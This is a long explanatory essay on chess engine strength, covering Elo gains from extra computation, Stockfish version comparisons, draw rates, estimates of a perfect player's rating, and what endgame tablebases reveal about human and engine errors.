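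Each doubling of thinking time adds less Elo in slower games, so the straight line doesn't hold over the whole range of thinking times. In games with a base of ten seconds, eight threads added 327 Elo, and a copy with eight times the time beat the copy with eight threads by another 66. Adding the two suggests that eight times the time added about 390 Elo, or 130 per doubling. With a base of a minute, each doubling added 73.

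Stockfish's developers also measured the value of searching one half-move deeper. The gain was 92 Elo when the engine went from two half-moves to three, 191 from seven to eight, and only 52 from 17 to 18. The computation needed for an extra half-move also grows with depth. In one search from the starting position, Stockfish 17.1 examined about 3,400 positions to reach depth 8 and about 243,000 to reach depth 18, so the total grew by a factor of roughly 1.5 per half-move on average.

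Part of this decline comes from draws, which compress Elo differences. The developers therefore also report a normalised Elo, which divides the winner's margin by how much results vary from game to game. On that scale the gain still fell by a factor of 2.5, from 263 to 105, compared with 3.7 in ordinary Elo, so deeper search also seems to have become less useful.

On the chess site Rebel, the programmer Ed Schröder published a similar series in October 2021. He had Stockfish 14 play itself at between one and 16 seconds a move, and calculated the gain from each doubling:

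| Seconds per move | Gain for Stockfish 14 (Elo) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 37 |
| 2 to 4 | 35 |
| 4 to 8 | 15 |
| 8 to 16 | 27 |

The dip to 15 is probably noise, since each rating is based on 1,000 to 2,750 games. A doubling added about 28 Elo on average, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.24. Stockfish 14 was still improving. The copy with 16 seconds scored 53.4% against the copy with eight, although 89% of their games were draws.

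Schröder found much larger gains for weaker engines. Fruit 2.1, rated about 1,000 points below Stockfish 14, gained between 112 and 124 Elo from each of the four doublings, with no clear decline. Stockfish 11, about 200 points below Stockfish 14, gained 88 from the first doubling and 54 from the last. All these engines had the same amount of time, so that alone can't explain the differences. The engine's existing strength seems to matter, although its software design may also play a part. Schröder concluded that search was the main source of improvement for weaker engines, while the best ones increasingly needed better evaluation.

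Stockfish's own tests are less clear about whether newer versions gain less from extra time. In one series of very fast games, Stockfish 7 gained 38 Elo from 20% more time, and Stockfish 15 gained 25. In another, every version from 5 to 17.1 gained between 28 and 39 Elo from the same increase, with no strong trend across versions.

### Better software measured in time

New versions of Stockfish also keep beating old ones on the same hardware. The Stockfish project released version 18 on 31 January 2026 and reported a gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17. The size of that improvement is hard to judge because the Elo gap between the same two engines can be larger in fast games than in slow ones. The developers therefore use equivalent time odds, the multiple of the stronger engine's time that the weaker engine needs to score 50% against it.

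When Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time to match it. When Stockfish 17 had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 needed about 16 times as much. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the tests stopped at eight times as much time, when Stockfish 14 was still behind.

With balanced openings and equal time, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 fell from 108 Elo in the fast games to 72 in the slow ones. The time odds Stockfish 14 needed to catch up still grew, because the value of extra time fell by a larger proportion than the lead did. Quadrupling Stockfish 14's time made up 98 Elo in the fast games but only 52 in the slow ones. The number of doublings it needs is roughly the lead divided by the gain from each doubling, so that number rose when the lead shrank by a third and the gain by almost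 half. Each additional doubling also recovered less Elo than the one before, and going from four to eight times the time recovered just 12 Elo in the slow games.

The individual results show the same thing. Stockfish's testers play each opening twice with colours reversed and count which engine does better over the pair. From balanced openings, each test consisted of 35,840 pairs:

| | Fast games | Slow games |
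|---|---|---|
| Pairs won by Stockfish 17 | 19,151 | 13,475 |
| Tied pairs | 16,073 | 22,234 |
| Pairs won by Stockfish 14 | 616 | 131 |
| Stockfish 17's wins for each loss | 31 | 103 |

With more time, the two engines drew more often, which narrowed the Elo gap, but Stockfish 17 won almost all the games that weren't draws. A small Elo gap can therefore hide a large difference in how often two players make mistakes that matter. Time odds measure this difference better because frequent draws shrink both the Elo gap and the Elo gained from extra time, so much of the distortion cancels out. Unlike an expected score, time odds also have no built-in upper limit.

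Search depth is a more misleading measure of software improvement. Stockfish 10 examined about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49 half-moves from the starting position. But the newer engine reaches that depth partly by discarding more branches, so it isn't 338 times as efficient.

### How much progress came from hardware?

The best chess programs have improved steadily for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress in the top ratings on a Swedish list of chess computers from 1984 to 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth about four years, and it may be a peculiarity of that list. These ratings reflect both faster computers and better programs, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

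In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments that would help answer the title's question. He wanted to know how easily software can improve, because this affects how fast AI might one day improve itself. One experiment would run an old engine on the hardware of its time and find how little computation a new engine needs to beat it. The other would run the new engine on modern hardware and find how much extra computation the old one needs. The answers could differ a lot, because programmers design engines for the computers they have.

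*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attempts the second experiment. It first tested Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, but Rebel lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish, which made the gap impossible to measure. It then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. Over those eight years, good home processors had become about eight times faster at running Stockfish, and giving Stockfish 3 that much extra computation closed 189 Elo of the gap.

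Hardware's share of the total gain depends on how the gain is measured. When Stockfish versions play each other, Stockfish 13 leads Stockfish 3 by 631 Elo, so hardware accounts for 30%. On a rating list that includes many other engines, the lead is only 379 Elo, and hardware accounts for half. Counting in doublings avoids this problem. Software contributed a factor of 32, or five doublings, and hardware a factor of eight, or three doublings, so hardware's share is about three-eighths. However, all the games lasted 30 seconds or less. Software's share might be larger at normal playing speeds, because newer software can offset a larger time handicap in slower games, as it did between Stockfish 14 and 17.

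By contrast, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* attributes half or more of the improvement in each of its five fields to computing power. The results differ partly because the paper credits computing power with the algorithm changes that programmers needed to make use of faster computers, while the Stockfish experiment counts every improvement to the program as software. The Stockfish comparison also starts in 2013, long after the rapid hardware progress of the 1990s. Both ways of counting are valid because hardware and software don't contribute separately. A better evaluation may add little strength on a machine too slow to run it, and faster hardware may not help a program that can't use the speed.

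### How far engines are above the human champion

The most detailed estimate of the distance between an engine and the best human comes from the ladder of matches in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. It starts with Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, which had a rating of 3302 when it searched about 17.5 million positions per move. Its author repeatedly halved that number, had each version play the one above it, and subtracted the measured loss from the rating. The following are some of the steps:

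| Positions searched per move | Reduction in computation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | None | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 16 times | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 128 times | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 256 times | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 1,024 times | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 4,096 times | 1903 |

Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851 in 1999, two years after he lost to Deep Blue. On this ladder, Stockfish 8 falls to that level when its computation is cut by a factor of about 200, to around 80,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined more than twice that many in a millisecond, and a good home processor from 2021 could search 80,000 in about the same time.

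The factor of 200 is a rough estimate. The starting rating comes from a list of engines, whose scale may not match the human one. Matches between versions of the same engine also exaggerate differences, as the gap between Stockfish 3 and 13 showed. If they did so as much here, each halving of computation would lower the rating by less than the table suggests, and computation would have to fall by a factor of nearly 800 to bring Stockfish 8 down to Kasparov's level. An earlier experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that modern chess software is worth two to three orders of magnitude of computation, and that Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on a desktop computer from 1994. The later post changed that date to 1997. Current engines should have a larger margin than Stockfish 8, because their software is better.

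Extra computation adds much more strength near the human champion's level than above it. The first four halvings of computation lowered Stockfish 8's rating by a total of 97 Elo, and the next four lowered it by another 403. An engine can therefore lose most of its computation and still be much stronger than any human. This is evidence that a player can have a decisive advantage without approaching perfect play, unless even the reduced engine was already close to it.

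The top of the curve doesn't settle that question. The first halving reduced Stockfish 8's strength by only 14 Elo in a 100-game match, too few games to distinguish such a small difference from zero. Stockfish 8 may have had few serious mistakes left to correct at that speed. Or it may have been making many mistakes that its opponent, a slower copy of itself, failed to exploit, so the games still ended in draws.

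## Do the draws between top chess engines show that they play almost perfectly?

Top chess engines draw so often partly because they play very well and partly because a player can make some mistakes in chess without losing. If chess is a draw with perfect play, two perfect engines would draw every game, and the best engines now draw almost every game from ordinary openings. But two engines that make mistakes will also draw if neither can exploit the other's, and matches from lopsided openings show that even the newest version of Stockfish still makes mistakes that change results.

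Nobody has proved that chess is a draw with perfect play, but people have long believed it. *Chess Draws*, a collection of historical quotations, includes an 1889 passage in which the world champion Wilhelm Steinitz wrote that all experts by then conceded that chess is a draw. He added that moving first is worth less than a pawn.

### How often top engines draw

Stockfish's developers say that top engines draw nearly all their games against opponents of similar strength when they start from the normal position or any other balanced opening, especially with plenty of time or powerful hardware. In September 2025 Stockfish played 100 fast games with no set openings against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's methods, and 99 were draws. Leela won the other game only because Stockfish ran out of time in a winning position (Uski, 2025, *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in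 100 games match*). If chess is a draw with perfect play, Leela must have made a losing mistake in that game.

Longer thinking times produce more draws. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev and colleagues (2020) had AlphaZero play itself at chess and several variants. It played 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move under each set of rules, and the slower games always ended in draws more often.

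Correspondence chess takes this much further. Players have about five days per move on average and may use engines. CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America, has published the results of the first 32 world championship finals, and reports by the event's commissioner cover the two since then:

| World correspondence final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
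| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |
| 34th | 2024– | 100% of finished games |

Most of the recent wins had little to do with one engine outplaying another. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of his 16 games, which accounts for most of the 17 decisive games. Jon Edwards took the title with two wins, and he writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of them came from a clerical error. In the 33rd final, all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, as Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Ten players who had drawn all their other games shared the title. By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, and "unfortunately" all of them were draws, as Tani (2026) noted in *Report of the Title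 Tournament Commissioner*.

In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), by contrast, draws have become less common, even though the engines have not got worse. Each season ends with a 100-game match called the superfinal. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in the match that ended in February 2019, 43 in September 2025 and 36 in April 2026, when Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 41 wins to 23. The organisers choose the openings, and Chessdom remarked of an earlier season that engines are now so strong that only risky openings produce decisive games.

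### How draws compress an Elo lead

In an example from Stockfish's developers, an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It scores 19 + 79/2 = 58.5 points out of 100, so the odds in the Elo formula are 0.585/0.415, or about 1.41, and its lead is 400 × log10(1.41), or about 60 Elo. Without the draws, it wins 19 of 21 games, which gives odds of 9.5 to 1 and a lead of about 390 Elo.

The 60-point gap correctly predicts the stronger engine's score under those conditions, while the 390-point gap describes which engine is likely to win when a game isn't drawn, so neither is the only correct measure of the gap.

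Frequent draws also limit how large a lead can be. If the stronger player never loses and a share d of the games are draws, its expected score is 1 − d/2, and its lead is

D = 400 × log10((2 − d)/d).

| Share of games drawn | Largest possible lead (Elo) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 191 |
| 79% | 74 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 99% | 3 |

If a perfect player won one game in ten against Stockfish and drew the rest, its Elo rating would be only 35 points higher, however many mistakes Stockfish made in the drawn games. A flattening Elo curve in matches from balanced openings is therefore weak evidence that engines have no mistakes left to correct.

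### Unbalanced openings and game pairs

To get more decisive games, testers start from positions that already favour one side. Engines once measured an advantage in pawns, but Stockfish's scale now reflects the chance of winning. An evaluation of +1.0 means White wins half the time against an equally strong opponent, in games with one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. At 0.0, nearly every game is a draw.

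Positions near +1.0 separate engines best because they are close to the line between a win for White and a draw, so a small difference in skill may decide the result. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one contributor said that openings at +0.80 would almost always lead to draws. If the opening is too lopsided, whichever engine has White wins, which also reveals little. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a user made this complaint about Stockfish's collection of unbalanced openings. The developers replied that they were monitoring the problem but saw no urgent need to change the collection.

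Scoring by colour-reversed pairs makes up for the unfair openings, because the pair is tied if both engines win with White. The choice of openings made a large difference when Stockfish's developers played version 17 against version 14 with equal time, in 35,840 pairs of slow games from each collection:

| | Balanced openings | Unbalanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won by Stockfish 17 | 37.6% | 84.8% |
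| Tied pairs | 62.0% | 14.7% |
| Pairs won by Stockfish 14 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary Elo lead | 72 | 164 |
| Game-pair Elo lead | 205 | 221 |

The lead in ordinary Elo more than doubled, although the engines and time limits were the same. Game-pair Elo, in the last row, is much less sensitive to the openings because it leaves out tied pairs. It is 100 × log10(W/L), where W is the number of pairs the stronger engine won and L is the number it lost, with a 2–0 result counting twice. The ratio of W to L was 112 to 1 from balanced openings (14,671 to 131) and 162 to 1 from unbalanced ones.

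Game pairs can also prove that an engine made mistakes, even though nobody knows the true value of the opening. Suppose the position is worth V points to White with perfect play, where V is 1, ½ or 0. A perfect player would score at least V with White and at least 1 − V with Black, for a total of at least one point out of two. A perfect player therefore never loses a pair, so an engine that loses one must have made at least one mistake that changed the result.

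By this test, Stockfish 14 made such a mistake in at least 85% of the pairs from unbalanced openings, and Stockfish 17 did so in at least 195 pairs. The true figures could be higher, because a tied pair can contain mistakes by both sides that cancel out.

The strongest engines fail the test too. The account of the 2025 superfinal in *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) implies that Stockfish won 19 of the 50 pairs and Leela won five. In 16 others each engine won once, and in the remaining ten both games were draws. So Stockfish made a result-changing mistake in at least five pairs, and Leela in at least 19. (Leela lost one game on time in a drawn position, but it would have lost that pair anyway.)

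New versions continue to win more of these pairs. Stockfish 17 and 18 each gained up to 46 Elo over the version before. Version 19, released less than a year after version 18, gains up to 44 Elo over it and wins more than three times as many pairs as it loses. It still loses some pairs to version 18, so it can't be perfect either.

Progress can seem to have nearly stopped when it is measured only with balanced openings. According to another contributor to *ELO rating*, Stockfish's developers stopped testing new versions with balanced openings in June 2023, because decisive games had become too rare to justify the computing time. Computer Chess Index (2026) still uses balanced openings and publishes three ratings for each version. These ratings rose by 159 to 303 points from Stockfish 11 to 15, a little over two years, but by only 22 to 92 points from Stockfish 15 to 18, almost four years.

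### Estimates of a perfect player's rating

If chess is a draw with perfect play, there must be a limit to how far anyone can be rated above a player who almost never loses. Several people have estimated the highest possible rating, and most of their figures fall between 3500 and 4000, close to the ratings engines already have on some lists.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who designs statistical tests for cheating at chess, has the most developed method for estimating the rating of perfect play. He uses an engine to measure how often players choose its preferred move and how much value they lose on average when they choose another. Both measures improve steadily with a player's rating, so he extends the trend to zero error. In *truth from zero* (2017) he put the rating of perfect play no higher than 3500 or 3600. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, a magazine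 profile, quotes him putting it at 3600, at a time when the best engines were rated 3200 or 3300.

Regan's more recent results vary too much to locate a ceiling. His University at Buffalo notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), show that extending the trend to 100% agreement with the engine gives a rating above 5000. That target is too strict, since top engines agree with one another only about 75% of the time. Using 75% instead brings the estimate back into the expected range. Extending the trend to zero average error gave 3193 for games from the second half of 2024, well below the ratings of existing engines. The same method gave more than 4600 for online blitz games, which use a different rating scale.

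The engine that Regan uses to judge the moves is also too weak for this purpose. He runs it with limits that reduce its strength to about 3100 or 3200, and he warns that any estimate above 3100 needs other evidence. In the forum discussion *Regan's conundrum*, Laskos objected to rating people by engine analysis at all, because human moves often serve different long-term aims, especially in quiet positions. Another contributor replied that the method fits players' ratings extremely well over millions of games. That is a convincing defense of the method for humans, but a good fit at 2500 doesn't show that the relationship stays linear beyond 3500.

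Regan also has a simpler argument that avoids this extrapolation. He calls a player "top-class" if it can score at least 25% against every possible opponent. He thinks it plausible that the best engines already meet this standard on ordinary hardware at slow time limits, provided they vary their moves a little. Otherwise, an opponent who knew the program could steer it into a position it always gets wrong. An opponent who scores 75% is rated 400 × log10(3), or about 191, Elo points higher, which Regan rounds to 200. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be more than about 200 points above it.

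The arithmetic is sound, but the premise assumes much of what the argument is supposed to establish. An engine's results against the people and engines it has played don't show how it would do against a much stronger player. The conclusion is also weaker than it seems, because Stockfish could be within 200 points of the ceiling and still score only 25% against a perfect player, losing half its games and drawing the rest.

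Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, puts the Elo limit at about 4000. Friedel (2026) argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that a sufficiently strong player could always steer the game to a draw, so no amount of extra skill would beat it. This explains why there should be a ceiling, but not why it should be 4000 instead of 3700 or 5000. Around 2010, one reader extrapolated the rise in draws as engines became stronger and had more time, and estimated a ceiling of about 3800. He now thinks 3700 may be closer. However, the share of draws depends heavily on the openings, so someone who extrapolated from recent superfinals would find draws becoming rarer and no ceiling.

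All of these estimates also treat perfect play as a single level of strength. In the forum discussion *Perfect play*, one contributor pointed out that a player who never worsens the theoretical result would usually draw with Stockfish, because it wouldn't choose moves to make Stockfish blunder. The plain perfect player had the same problem in nine men's morris. The player that scores highest against Stockfish might not even be perfect, since it could make a theoretically losing move that Stockfish would predictably answer wrongly.

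### Fortresses and other misjudged positions

Engines still misjudge some positions that people find easy. In a fortress, the side with less material has arranged its pieces so that the other side can't break through. A person may see that no plan makes progress and stop calculating, but an engine keeps searching, finds no immediate draw and still counts the extra pieces as an advantage. Its evaluation may show a win until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, under which a game is drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

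In two games of the TCEC superfinal that ended in January 2025, Leela drew by setting up a fortress, a defensive position in which its rook held out against Stockfish's queen. Stockfish's evaluation showed a win for a while in one of them, according to *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Leela won the other game from the same opening each time, so it won both pairs. Stockfish must therefore have made at least one result-changing mistake in each pair. Entering the fortress may not have been the mistake, because other moves might not have won either.

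A wrong evaluation does no harm if every alternative also draws. It does harm when the engine passes up a real winning chance for a position where its opponent has a fortress, or when the engine is losing and misses a fortress that would save it. Such positions are rare in practice, so they show that engines misjudge some positions but not that these errors lose them many points.

Misjudgements also occur in ordinary attacking play. In the last game of the 2025 superfinal, Leela gave up a pawn to attack Stockfish's king. Stockfish's evaluation of its own position was rising, while Leela's evaluation showed no danger. The engines disagreed about who stood better, so at least one was badly wrong. By the time Leela's evaluation changed, it was too late to stop Stockfish's attack, and Leela lost.

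A more accurate player may find many mistakes in games that seem free of them today. Edwards recently used modern engines to check his old correspondence games, which he had regarded highly, and found serious errors in almost all of them. The players couldn't see those errors at the time, though this doesn't prove that current games are equally flawed.

### How much error can a defender afford?

Chess has only three results, but positions can be better or worse by small degrees, and a wide range of them are draws. A player can therefore make a series of slightly inferior moves, each making the position less comfortable, and still have a draw. In the Lichess discussion, one contributor said it takes many accumulated inaccuracies to lose, and another answered "No. It takes one mistake." Both are right in a sense. If the game starts as a draw, losing it requires a single move that turns it into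 a loss, but earlier inaccuracies make that mistake more likely by leaving the defender with fewer safe moves.

This margin lets a player draw against a stronger opponent. *Pre-release study about draw rates and diminishing returns* (Schröder, 2021) describes a match in which one copy of Stockfish 14 had 12 times as much time as the other. The copy with more time examined about 3.3 billion positions per move, compared with 264 million for the other, and searched about 15 half-moves deeper. The first 12 games were all draws, and the copy with more time won only one of 23. The two copies use the same evaluation function, so they may misjudge the same positions. A different engine, Dragon 2.5, won three of its first eight games with the same time advantage.

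The chess programmer Larry Kaufman replied that the openings would largely decide such matches. He expected almost all games to be drawn if they started from positions evaluated near zero. If one side started half a pawn or more ahead, he expected the copy with more time to win many games from the better side and draw the others. On this view, extra skill helps most when the opening leaves the defender close to losing.

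An unfamiliar opponent is a tougher test than a copy of the same program. When AlphaZero played Stockfish in 2017, it won 28 games, lost none and drew 72, a lead of about 100 Elo. Regan noted that Stockfish played under several handicaps, including a fixed minute for every move and very little memory relative to its hardware. Even so, AlphaZero, though clearly better, usually couldn't beat it, and Stockfish drew half of its games as Black.

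One contributor to the Lichess discussion inferred that Stockfish, with three minutes per move, would already draw most of its games from the starting position against any future engine. He estimated that Stockfish could win even occasionally from a balanced position only against opponents more than 200 points weaker. He also said it is much easier to beat an engine 300 points weaker than to lose to one 300 points stronger, because the weaker engine makes more losing mistakes, while the stronger one can win only if its opponent makes one. When another contributor insisted that a better engine would always beat the current one, someone asked whether two wins and 998 draws would count as beating it.

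Nobody can test this prediction until the stronger engine exists, and AlphaZero's success is a reason for caution. If the prediction is right, though, even a perfect player would have no decisive advantage over Stockfish in ordinary chess. A defender can draw against a better player if its mistakes stay within the margin, and Stockfish's usually would. Stockfish already has a decisive advantage over people, and over old engines such as Rebel 6, because their mistakes are far too large for that.

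### Games without draws

Hex can't end in a draw, so a weaker player can't escape defeat with one. Go usually avoids draws through komi, the points White receives as compensation for moving second. With a komi of 7.5, the scores can't be equal, because players score only whole points on the board.

With no draws in these games, one side is already winning at the start, and every mistake that changes the result turns a win into a loss. A player with a comfortable lead can still make small errors safely, but the two players can't both have that safety at once, whereas in a drawn chess position they can. Equally skilled players who take turns going first still split their games evenly, so an equal score wouldn't show how well they play. When one player is better, there are no draws to narrow the Elo gap.

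Smaller mistakes can change the result when a game is closer to the line between one result and another. Suppose perfect play in Go gives Black seven more points than White on the board. With a komi of 7.5, White would be winning by half a point, and an error that lost White a single point would give Black the win. Unbalanced chess openings create similar conditions by starting the game close to the line between a draw and a win.

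## What do complete endgame tables show about strong play?

Endgame tables now give the result of perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, so anyone can check whether a move in one of them was a mistake. These checks show that even grandmasters and engines far stronger than most of their opponents make mistakes in such positions. Perfect knowledge of these endings now adds little to an engine's results. Tables of up to six pieces added about 14.5 Elo to Stockfish 6 but only about 1 to Stockfish 17.1, too little to distinguish from zero.

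### Working backwards from checkmate

Programmers build chess tables by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards, as the checkers team did for its databases. Take king and rook against king. The program lists every arrangement of the three pieces, once with each side to move, and marks those in which Black is checkmated. In one of them, Black's king is in the corner on a8, White's king is on b6 and the rook is on c8. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.)

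The program then applies two rules over and over:

- With White to move, a position is won if at least one move leads to a position already marked as lost for Black. If the rook is on c1 instead of c8, White can move it up the column and give checkmate, so that position is a win in one move.
- With Black to move, a position is lost if every legal move leads to a position already marked as won for White. If Black's king is on b8, with White's pieces on b6 and c1, its only legal move is into the corner, so Black is lost.

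Applying the first rule again gives a win in two moves. If White's king is on a6 instead of b6 and it is White's turn, moving the king to b6 produces the lost position for Black just described. The longest win in this ending takes 16 moves. When another round marks nothing new, every position still unmarked is a draw, including those where Black can take the rook.

As in checkers, the program has to solve the smaller endings first, because captures lead to them. In chess, it also has to start with the endings that can follow a pawn promotion, which have the same number of pieces.

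### How far the tables reach

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free set of seven-piece endgame tables in 2018, according to *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess. The set takes up 18 terabytes in their compressed format, Syzygy, while an earlier seven-piece set took up 140.

| Pieces | Distinct positions | Size in Syzygy format |
|---|---|---|
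| 3 | 368,079 | 26 kilobytes |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 megabytes |
| 5 | 26 billion | 980 megabytes |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18 terabytes |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |

Even the seven-piece tables cover fewer than one in 10^25 of all chess positions.

Only part of the eight-piece set exists. In February 2026, Lichess' *Op1* announced tables for endings in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same column. Neither of those pawns can promote until something is captured, and any capture leads to a seven-piece ending with a known result, so Marc Bourzutschky could generate these tables without the rest of the eight-piece set. The tables take up about 69 terabytes. They cover only 1.3% of eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games, because a game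 starts with eight such pairs of pawns and often at least one survives.

De Man released a program in 2026 that can in principle build the other eight-piece tables on an ordinary computer with a lot of disk space. He reported in May, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, that he had built two of the 2,520 tables needed. One of them, four knights against two rooks, took less than six hours, but he estimated 12 or 13 days for the largest tables without pawns and about a month for the largest with one pawn. He didn't expect a full set before the end of 2030, and thought the real problem was finding someone to store it.

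The tables contain forced wins far longer than people had imagined. The longest known takes 262 moves to reach checkmate with six pieces and 549 with seven. In ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), Bourzutschky prefers to count only the moves until a capture, promotion or checkmate, because a few preliminary exchanges can artificially lengthen a mate. By that measure, the record is 243 moves with six pieces and 517 with seven. With eight, the longest win he found in the endings without pawns took 584 moves, though many people had expected the record to pass 1,000.

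### What the tables revealed about people

Endgame tables show that some textbook verdicts were wrong. In 1851, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling published a fortress that was supposed to let a knight hold out against two bishops. In fact the bishops generally win, though they may need 66 moves to take the knight. Experts had also considered rook and bishop against two knights a draw, but the rook's side wins in 95% of positions. The World Chess Federation responded by extending the fifty-move limit for certain endings, but it restored the ordinary limit in 1992, so many of these forced wins are draws under the rules of actual play.

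People can see the winning moves in an endgame table without being able to understand them. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* describes a 262-move win in which a rook and knight beat two knights. If Black's king starts one square to the side, the win takes only 121 moves, and if it starts on any of three other nearby squares, the position is a draw. ChessBase thought it quite likely that nobody would ever understand the point of the moves.

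Even masters can struggle against the best defence in an ending with only four pieces, king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen almost always wins, and never needs more than 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* recalls that grandmasters and international masters had trouble beating Ken Thompson's table for this ending. Peter Leko, then a boy and later a leading grandmaster, also failed at first. He worked out a method in bed that night and won the next morning with flawless play.

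The best evidence on how often people go wrong comes from *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016). The paper used tables of up to six pieces to check 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 decisions from about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. It left out lost positions, because no move can make those worse.

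The error rate depended heavily on β, the share of legal moves that were mistakes. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple formula roughly fits the data:

error rate = β/(c − (c − 1)β).

It describes a player who is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given mistake. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players, which gives these approximate error rates:

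| Share of legal moves that are mistakes | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

The difficulty of the position affected how often players made mistakes more than their rating did. Players rated 2700 made mistakes more often in positions where 90% of the possible moves were wrong than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. In a few common positions with a forced win, stronger amateurs made more mistakes than weaker ones.

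Elite players make mistakes that change the result even in the simplest part of the game, when only six pieces are left, and they still beat nearly everyone. Their advantage over other people therefore can't depend on perfect play.

The new eight-piece tables show similar mistakes in famous games. According to Lichess, Tigran Petrosian had a winning ending against Viktor Korchnoi in 1976 but only drew, and Korchnoi won another in 2001 after several errors by both players. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, analysts took about thirty years to establish that Black had only one drawing move. Lichess picked these games as examples, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

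### How often engines go wrong

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran the same kind of test on Leela Chess Zero. They checked its choice in every three- and four-piece position from a set of basic endings where a mistake was possible. They compared a strong network, rated 3062 in games against other versions of itself, with an early one rated 1717. Each network played once by instinct, choosing the move it rated most promising, and once with a search limited to 400 simulations. Adding up their counts for the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions in all, gives these error rates:

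| | No search | Search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 10% | 0.8% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network made 47,581 mistakes without search and 714 with it, or one in about 29,000 positions. With three pieces and a search, it made none. (These rates aren't comparable with the human ones, because people's positions came from real games and Leela's included every possible arrangement.)

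A short search could also mislead. In one position, Leela needed about 12,000 simulations before it stopped ranking first a king move that threw away the win. Because 400 simulations is very few for a serious game, most of the remaining errors might disappear in normal play. The tests also date from 2021.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1 and to a 1% sample of some five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish made a mistake in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. A search of 400 positions greatly reduced the errors in the four groups where they tried it. These figures probably understate Stockfish's strength, because the researchers set it to play at a rating of 2850.

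Some of the errors would surprise a human player. With a king, queen and rook against a king and pawn, Stockfish failed to choose a winning move in 0.26% of winning positions. In 87% of those failures the pawn was under attack, a situation in which people usually capture it.

Search did much less to correct mistakes in Go. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Go has no endgame tables because the board fills up instead of emptying, but some late positions split into separate regions that a program can solve exactly. The study used 120 such positions, each a win for White by half a point. An exact solver playing White beat KataGo in all 120. When KataGo played White and searched 100 positions per move, it won 109 and lost 11. On a separate set of problems, raising the search from 100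 to more than 100,000 positions helped only a little, and KataGo still failed to solve many of them.

KataGo led by only half a point, so it had no room for error, and perfect play was worth more here than in a typical game.

### What the tables are worth to an engine

Engines consult the tables during their search, so a table can help long before the ending appears on the board. If one line of play leads to a won six-piece ending and another to a drawn one, the engine can choose the winning line without searching further. Stockfish's developers measured the benefit by playing each version with six-piece tables against the same version without them. Each side had 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the games started from unbalanced openings.

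| Version of Stockfish | Gain from six-piece tables (Elo) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 16.2 |
| 11 | 15.8 |
| 12 | 7.2 |
| 13 | 11.1 |
| 14 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 2.7 |
| 17.1 | 1.3 |

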